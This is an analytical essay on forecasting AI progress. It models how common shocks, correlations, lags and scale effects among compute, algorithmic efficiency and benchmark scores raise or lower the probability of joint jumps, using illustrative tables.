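P(all three jump) = 0.02 + 0.98 × q³ = 2.0%

P(at least one jumps) = 1 − 0.98 × (1 − q)³ = 10.7%

| Outcome in a year (illustrative) | Independent series | With a 2% common shock |
|---|---|---|
| All three jump | 0.0125% | 2.0% |
| Exactly two jump | 0.71% | 0.27% |
| Exactly one jumps | 13.5% | 8.5% |
| None jumps | 85.7% | 89.3% |

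The average number of jumps is 0.15 a year in both columns. The common shock concentrates them in fewer years, so years with no jumps and years in which all three drivers jump both become more common. A triple jump happens on average once in 50 years instead of once in 8,000. The chance of at least one triple jump in a decade rises from about 0.1% to 18%.

Actuaries use the same arithmetic for two people exposed to the same disasters. In the two-life model in *Special Case*, disasters arrive at a constant rate λ and multiply each person's chance of surviving t years by e^(−λt). The chance that both survive includes this factor only once, because the same disasters threaten both people. Multiplying their individual chances would count it twice and understate the chance that both survive. The chance of a year with no jumps rises in the table for the same reason.

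Nearly all of the 2.0% comes from the common shock, so the probability of that shock matters far more than the exact chance of each separate jump. Even a shock with a 0.5% probability per year would raise the chance of a triple jump to 0.51%, about 40 times what it would be if the jumps were independent.

A shock need not hit every series each time. Suppose that an event with a probability of 4% a year makes each series jump half the time. Each series still has a 2% chance a year of a jump caused by the event. If the three series respond to it independently, the chance that all three jump in a year is 0.55%. If they always respond together, it is 2.0%. A forecaster therefore needs to know how often the same event moves all the series, and cannot infer this from how often it moves each one.

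Lindskog and McNeil show the same effect with storms. In their example, France averages five losses a year and Germany six, so the expected total over five years is 55, regardless of how the losses depend on each other. The variance of the total is also 55 if no storm can cause losses in both countries. It rises to 85 if storms can hit both but the two countries' losses are otherwise unrelated, and to 95 if the losses coincide as often as possible.

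They also prove that the numbers of two kinds of loss are independent only if no event can cause both. That condition can't always be met. If a surge in funding has a 60% chance of making compute jump and a 50% chance of making efficiency jump, some surges must cause both, because the two chances add up to more than 100%.

The common-shock model can only produce zero or positive correlation, so it cannot represent an AI lab with a fixed budget that buys more chips by hiring fewer researchers.

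### Adding two deviations

Effective compute can also jump because compute and efficiency are both somewhat above trend in the same year. Let u be the deviation of log training compute from its trend, and let a be the deviation of log efficiency. Effective compute is the product of compute and efficiency, so its log deviation is u + a. The variance of the sum is

Var(u + a) = σ_u² + σ_a² + 2 × ρ × σ_u × σ_a

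where σ_u and σ_a are the standard deviations and ρ is the correlation between u and a. When both standard deviations are 0.3, this is 0.18 × (1 + ρ). Effective compute is ten times its trend when the sum reaches 1. If the deviations follow a normal distribution, the probability of exceeding that level is:

| Correlation (illustrative) | Standard deviation of the sum | Chance of exceeding trend tenfold |
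|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.30 | 0.04% |
| 0 | 0.42 | 0.9% |
| +0.5 | 0.52 | 2.7% |
| +1 | 0.60 | 4.8% |

A correlation of +0.5 makes a tenfold jump about three times as likely as it would be under independence, and a correlation of −0.5 makes it about twenty times less likely. The effect is asymmetric because a tenfold jump is already far out in the tail of the distribution, where a small reduction in the spread removes most of the remaining probability.

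Effective compute can reach 10 times its trend in a year when neither compute nor efficiency jumps. If each is 3.2 times its trend, their product is 10 times its trend, but each is only 1.67 standard deviations above trend, below the threshold of two for a jump. A capability series could therefore show a clear jump even though neither input did.

With a threshold of two standard deviations, each input jumps in 2.3% of years. Two inputs jump in the same year 0.05% of the time if they are independent, and 0.41% of the time if their correlation is +0.5.

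The chance of a joint jump depends on the form of the dependence as well as the correlation. Under a normal distribution with a correlation of +0.5, efficiency has an 18% chance of jumping in a year when compute jumps. In the common-shock example, the chance is 42%. The difference widens for more extreme jumps, because as the threshold rises this chance falls towards zero under a normal distribution, but need not fall under common shocks if the shared events cause a similar share of the largest jumps. The growth in chip sales after the release of ChatGPT looked more like a single large event than a run of small coincidences. If that is typical, a calculation based on a normal distribution will underestimate the chance of joint jumps.

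### When extra compute raises measured efficiency

Scale dependence creates a link between the two deviations even when funding does not move them together. Suppose that efficiency rises by 0.35 of any deviation in log compute, which is roughly how the Transformer's measured advantage over the LSTM grew in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. The deviation of effective compute becomes

u + (a + 0.35 × u) = 1.35 × u + a

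and its variance is

1.35² × 0.3² + 0.3² = 0.254

The chance of exceeding the trend tenfold rises from 0.9% to 2.4%. The 2.4% figure assumes that 0.3 is the standard deviation of only the part of efficiency's deviation that is unrelated to compute. If 0.3 is the standard deviation of the whole series, including its response to compute, the chance is 2.1%.

Whether to make this adjustment at all depends on which method's scaling curve the forecast uses to value extra compute.

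Suppose a lab trains a Transformer with ten times more compute than the trend predicted and changes nothing else. On the Transformer's own scaling curve, this is a tenfold increase in effective compute. An LSTM would have needed about 22 times more compute (10^1.35) to match the improvement. Both figures describe the same model with the same loss, so multiplying the Transformer's tenfold increase by 2.2 for its growing lead counts one event twice. If the compute term already uses the modern algorithm's scaling curve, the correct answer in the example is 0.9%, and 2.4% overstates it nearly threefold.

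Forethought warns that people can mistake continuing gains from one algorithm for new algorithms. In a study of joint jumps, a researcher who made this mistake would count a single large training run as a jump in compute, a jump in efficiency and a research breakthrough.

To calibrate their model, Cunningham and colleagues estimate the effect of training compute on capability from the scaling of existing models, and use the same number for the effect of algorithmic efficiency. They note that this is valid only if the gain from better algorithms does not depend on scale. If it does, the scaling data identify only the effect of compute. And if those data come from modern models, the estimated effect of compute already includes whatever those models gain from being large.

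A forecaster can justify adding a scale effect in two cases. The first is when the whole forecast, including the compute a future system is assumed to need, uses the LSTM as its reference. The second is when labs are adopting a method whose lead over the forecast's reference is still growing. In the second case, for example, if the compute term uses the curve for dense Transformers, the earlier estimates for mixture-of-experts models imply that efficiency rises by 0.06 to 0.10 of a compute deviation. The chance of a tenfold excess is then 1.1% to 1.2%, barely higher than if compute and efficiency were independent.

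Extra experiments differ because they produce new methods. In the earlier example based on Whitfill and colleagues' model, doubling experiment compute raised efficiency about 1.4-fold within six months, about half the compute deviation on a logarithmic scale. If efficiency always responded by half, the chance of a tenfold excess would be 3.2%. This estimate involves no double counting, whichever curve the compute term uses. But it is on the high side, because it assumes that experiment compute jumps as much as training compute and that research labour never limits progress.

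### Algorithms waiting for compute

So far, compute and efficiency have each been useful without the other. In the extreme model from Cunningham and colleagues,

C = min(A, T) × T

they are complements: once A is larger than T, capability stays at T² until compute grows.

Suppose that researchers improve their algorithms threefold every year, while training compute stays flat for two years and then rises tenfold:

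| Year (illustrative) | Algorithms, A | Compute, T | Capability, C | Measured efficiency, C/T |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 10,000 | 100 |
| 2 | 300 | 100 | 10,000 | 100 |
| 3 | 900 | 100 | 10,000 | 100 |
| 4 | 2,700 | 1,000 | 1,000,000 | 1,000 |

In year 4, compute rises tenfold and capability rises a hundredfold. Researchers calculate efficiency from capability and compute, so measured efficiency also rises tenfold, although the algorithms improve at the same rate as before. The larger training run releases gains that built up over the previous years. Some gains remain unreleased, because A is 2.7 times T.

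The effect of a compute shock in this model depends on how many unused gains have built up, so no single correlation describes it. Using the same deviations as before:

- When compute is plentiful and A is well below T, log capability deviates by u + a, as in the ordinary model. The chance of exceeding the trend tenfold is 0.9%.
- When compute is scarce and A is well above T, log capability deviates by 2 × u. Compute only has to exceed its trend 3.2-fold, and the chance is 4.8%.
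- When A and T are equal on trend, log capability deviates by u plus the smaller of u and a. The chance is 0.6%, because a shortfall in either one holds capability back.

In the balanced case, correlation between algorithms and compute matters slightly more than in the ordinary model, which is a simple product, because complementary inputs are most valuable when they increase together. A correlation of +0.5 raises the chance 3.4-fold, from 0.6% to 1.9%, compared with threefold in the ordinary model.

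The 4.8% requires a large stock of algorithms that would work well but that no one yet has enough compute to run. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that researchers have little incentive to look for such algorithms, and could not check that they worked without that compute. This makes a very large stock unlikely. A smaller stock is quite plausible, consisting of methods that looked promising in modest trials and could be used in the next big training run.

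### Two benchmarks, one model

Scores on different tests often rise together because the same model takes all of them. Let f be the part of a year's deviation that comes from a shared input, such as a larger training run, and let e₁ and e₂ be the parts specific to each benchmark. The two series are

x = f + e₁ and y = f + e₂

If e₁ and e₂ are independent of f and of each other, and have the same variance as each other, then

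correlation = Var(f) / (Var(f) + Var(e))

When the shared and specific parts are equally large, the correlation is 0.5. The chance that both benchmarks exceed two standard deviations in the same year is then 0.41% rather than 0.05%, as it was for compute and efficiency.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* gives a concrete version of the shared input. In its model, a score depends on the difference between a model's capability and a benchmark's difficulty:

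score = 1 / (1 + e^(−s × (capability − difficulty)))

The slope, s, determines how quickly scores rise with capability. Take three benchmarks with a slope of 2 and difficulties of 0, 2 and 3, and suppose that a new model raises capability from 2.0 to 2.5:

| Benchmark difficulty (illustrative) | Score before | Score after | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 98% | 99% | 1 point |
| 2 | 50% | 73% | 23 points |
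| 3 | 12% | 27% | 15 points |

Scores on the two harder benchmarks rise sharply together, but scores on the easiest one hardly move because they are already near the maximum. The correlation between two series of scores can therefore be low just because one test is too easy or too hard to show the change.

The real data fit this picture fairly well. One capability number per model explains on average 71% of the variation in scores on benchmarks with more than 25 results, and 81% on those with more than 40. It also explains 85% of the variation in the logarithm of METR's time horizon. But these figures come from models released over several years, so much of the agreement comes from the shared upward trend. They do not measure how closely the yearly deviations from that trend agree, which is what matters for joint jumps.

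Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, and worse on GeoBench, which uses images, while Google's Gemini models tended to show the reverse. The team takes this as weak evidence that labs specialise. When a lab puts extra effort into one skill, some benchmarks can jump while others stay on trend, so a shared capability score overstates how often all the series would jump together.

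Correlated benchmarks provide less independent evidence than the same number of uncorrelated ones. If 38 benchmarks all had a correlation of 0.5 with one another, their average would be about as noisy as the average of two independent ones. The number of series is also partly arbitrary. The team points out that splitting one benchmark into two similar halves doubles its weight without adding any data. The two halves would nearly always jump together, so someone counting joint jumps would record a coincidence that the split had created.

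### Lags

New funding takes from days to several years to become working chips, so comparing calendar years can miss much of a funding shock's effect.

Suppose that funding shocks arrive evenly through time and permanently change the levels of two series, one immediately and the other after a lag of L years. Let ρ be the correlation that their growth would have without the lag. Measured over periods of n years, the correlation is

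ρ × (1 − L/n)

as long as the lag is shorter than the period. The two series respond to the same shocks for all but L of the n years, so the overlap grows as the period lengthens. If the lag is longer than the period, the correlation is zero. With ρ = 0.5:

| Lag (illustrative) | Correlation over 1 year | Over 3 years | Over 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 3 months | 0.38 | 0.46 | 0.48 |
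| 1 year | 0 | 0.33 | 0.40 |
| 2 years | 0 | 0.17 | 0.30 |

If the two series are linked with a lag of one year, a study of yearly growth would find no connection, and a forecaster might conclude that they are independent. That mistake would be harmless in a forecast of next year, but a five-year forecast would understate the chance of a large jump. If yearly deviations with a standard deviation of 0.3 accumulate for five years, the chance that effective compute exceeds its trend by a factor of about 170 is 0.9% when the series are independent and 2.3% with the five-year correlation of 0.40.

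Lags also reduce the number of joint jumps from common shocks. If one series responds six months after the others, a shock that arrives at a random time has a 50% chance of moving them all in the same calendar year, so the chance of a triple jump would fall from 2.0% to about 1.0%. With two-year periods, the chance that all the responses fall in the same period rises to 75%, although the underlying connection is the same.

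Models of company defaults face the same problem, because one recession can push firms into default months apart. *Dependent Default Modeling through Multivariate Generalized Cox Processes* (2025) gives each firm its own process that rises over time and lets firms share some or all of the sudden increases, so they can default at the same time or at different times. A similar model for AI could represent a funding shock that affects hiring first, rented compute next and the largest training run last.

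The speed of these effects is uncertain. Whitfill and colleagues estimate that algorithmic progress would complete half of its adjustment to a new rate of compute growth within months, though somewhat more slowly if compute growth slows. Their main equations omit this delay, but they acknowledge that training alone takes some time after compute is acquired and before a better model can be deployed. If most of the response occurs within months, yearly data should capture a good part of it. Effects that depend on data-centre construction would mostly appear over longer periods.

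### Forecasts that already include the dependence

A forecaster who extrapolates a capability series directly does not need to add any correlation. If past surges in compute coincided with surges in efficiency, capability rose by the combined amount, and both the trend and the scatter around it already reflect this.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* projects that the leading models' capability score, which rose 0.55 units a year, will reach about 4.4 by October 2028, from about 2.65 for GPT-5. The calculation doesn't separate the growth due to compute, algorithms and spending. If all three tended to surge together in the past, the past scores reflect those surges.

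Adding the correlation again would be another form of double counting. Suppose a forecaster measures capability in effective compute and finds that yearly deviations have a standard deviation of 0.52. Two inputs with standard deviations of 0.3 and a correlation of +0.5 would produce this figure, which implies a 2.7% chance of a tenfold excess. If the forecaster then decides that the inputs are probably correlated and adds the covariance term a second time, the variance rises from 0.27 to 0.36 and the chance rises to 4.8%.

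Direct extrapolation includes only the dependence between drivers that appears in the record. A common shock with a 2% chance each year has an 82% chance of not occurring in a ten-year record, and a record without the shock cannot show its effect. The method also assumes that the drivers will keep interacting as they did. The Rosetta Stone paper notes that slower compute growth or AI-assisted research could change the trend. A forecast made with its method in September 2024 would have slightly underestimated the next year's progress, probably because reasoning models arrived just then.

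Uncertainty about a trend is also different from the size of yearly shocks. The team's 95% interval for the growth rate is 0.45 to 0.67 units a year, or 1.35 to 2.0 units over three years. This interval reflects how precisely the data determine the average rate, and is little guide to the chance of a sudden jump in one of those years. The same is true of Anson Ho's 80% interval of 2× to 50× a year for algorithmic progress. Treating that interval as ordinary yearly variation would give a standard deviation of about 0.55, nearly twice the 0.3 in these examples. If the true rate is steady but unknown, this would greatly overstate the chance of jumps.

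### A range of probabilities

There appears to be no published estimate of the correlation between yearly deviations from trend in compute, algorithmic efficiency and investment. The closest work is Whitfill's analysis of whether labs with better methods use more or less training data. It does not settle which is true, and it compares labs in the same year. Labs with better methods could use less data than other labs even if good years for funding raised compute and efficiency at every lab. The correlations of +0.5 and −0.5 in Whitfill's simulations are assumptions, like the ones here.

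A simple estimate from yearly data would not establish how strongly the drivers are correlated. If ten years of deviations showed a correlation of 0.3, the 95% interval would run from about −0.4 to 0.8, even with perfect measurements. There is even less data on jumps, because a series that jumps in 5% of years jumps once every 20 years on average, and leading AI companies have not existed for much more than ten.

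The results are therefore best given as a range, which also has to allow for different sizes of yearly deviation. The table gives the chance that effective compute exceeds its trend tenfold in one year:

| Standard deviation of each input (illustrative) | Correlation −0.5 | Correlation 0 | Correlation +0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | Below 0.001% | 0.02% | 0.2% |
| 0.3 | 0.04% | 0.9% | 2.7% |
| 0.4 | 0.6% | 3.9% | 7.4% |

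With a standard deviation of 0.3, the probability of a joint jump ranges from 0.04% to 2.7%. But raising the standard deviation from 0.3 to 0.4 increases this probability more than raising the correlation from 0 to +0.5. A forecaster concerned about sudden jumps should therefore put at least as much effort into measuring how much each series varies as how the series move together.

The probability that all three series jump in the same year is 0.0125% without the 2% common shock and 2.0% with it. Dependence affects this probability much more than it affects the total, because independent causes almost never produce three rare events at once.

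The low end of the range for effective compute needs care because a negative correlation in recorded data may come only from errors in estimates of training compute. Such errors cancel when compute and efficiency are added back together. In the earlier example, errors as large as the true deviations gave two independent series a recorded correlation of −0.5. The same errors would also raise the recorded standard deviations from 0.3 to 0.42. Using both recorded figures in the variance formula gives the correct chance of 0.9%. Combining the recorded correlation with the true standard deviation of 0.3 gives 0.04%, less than a twentieth of the correct figure.
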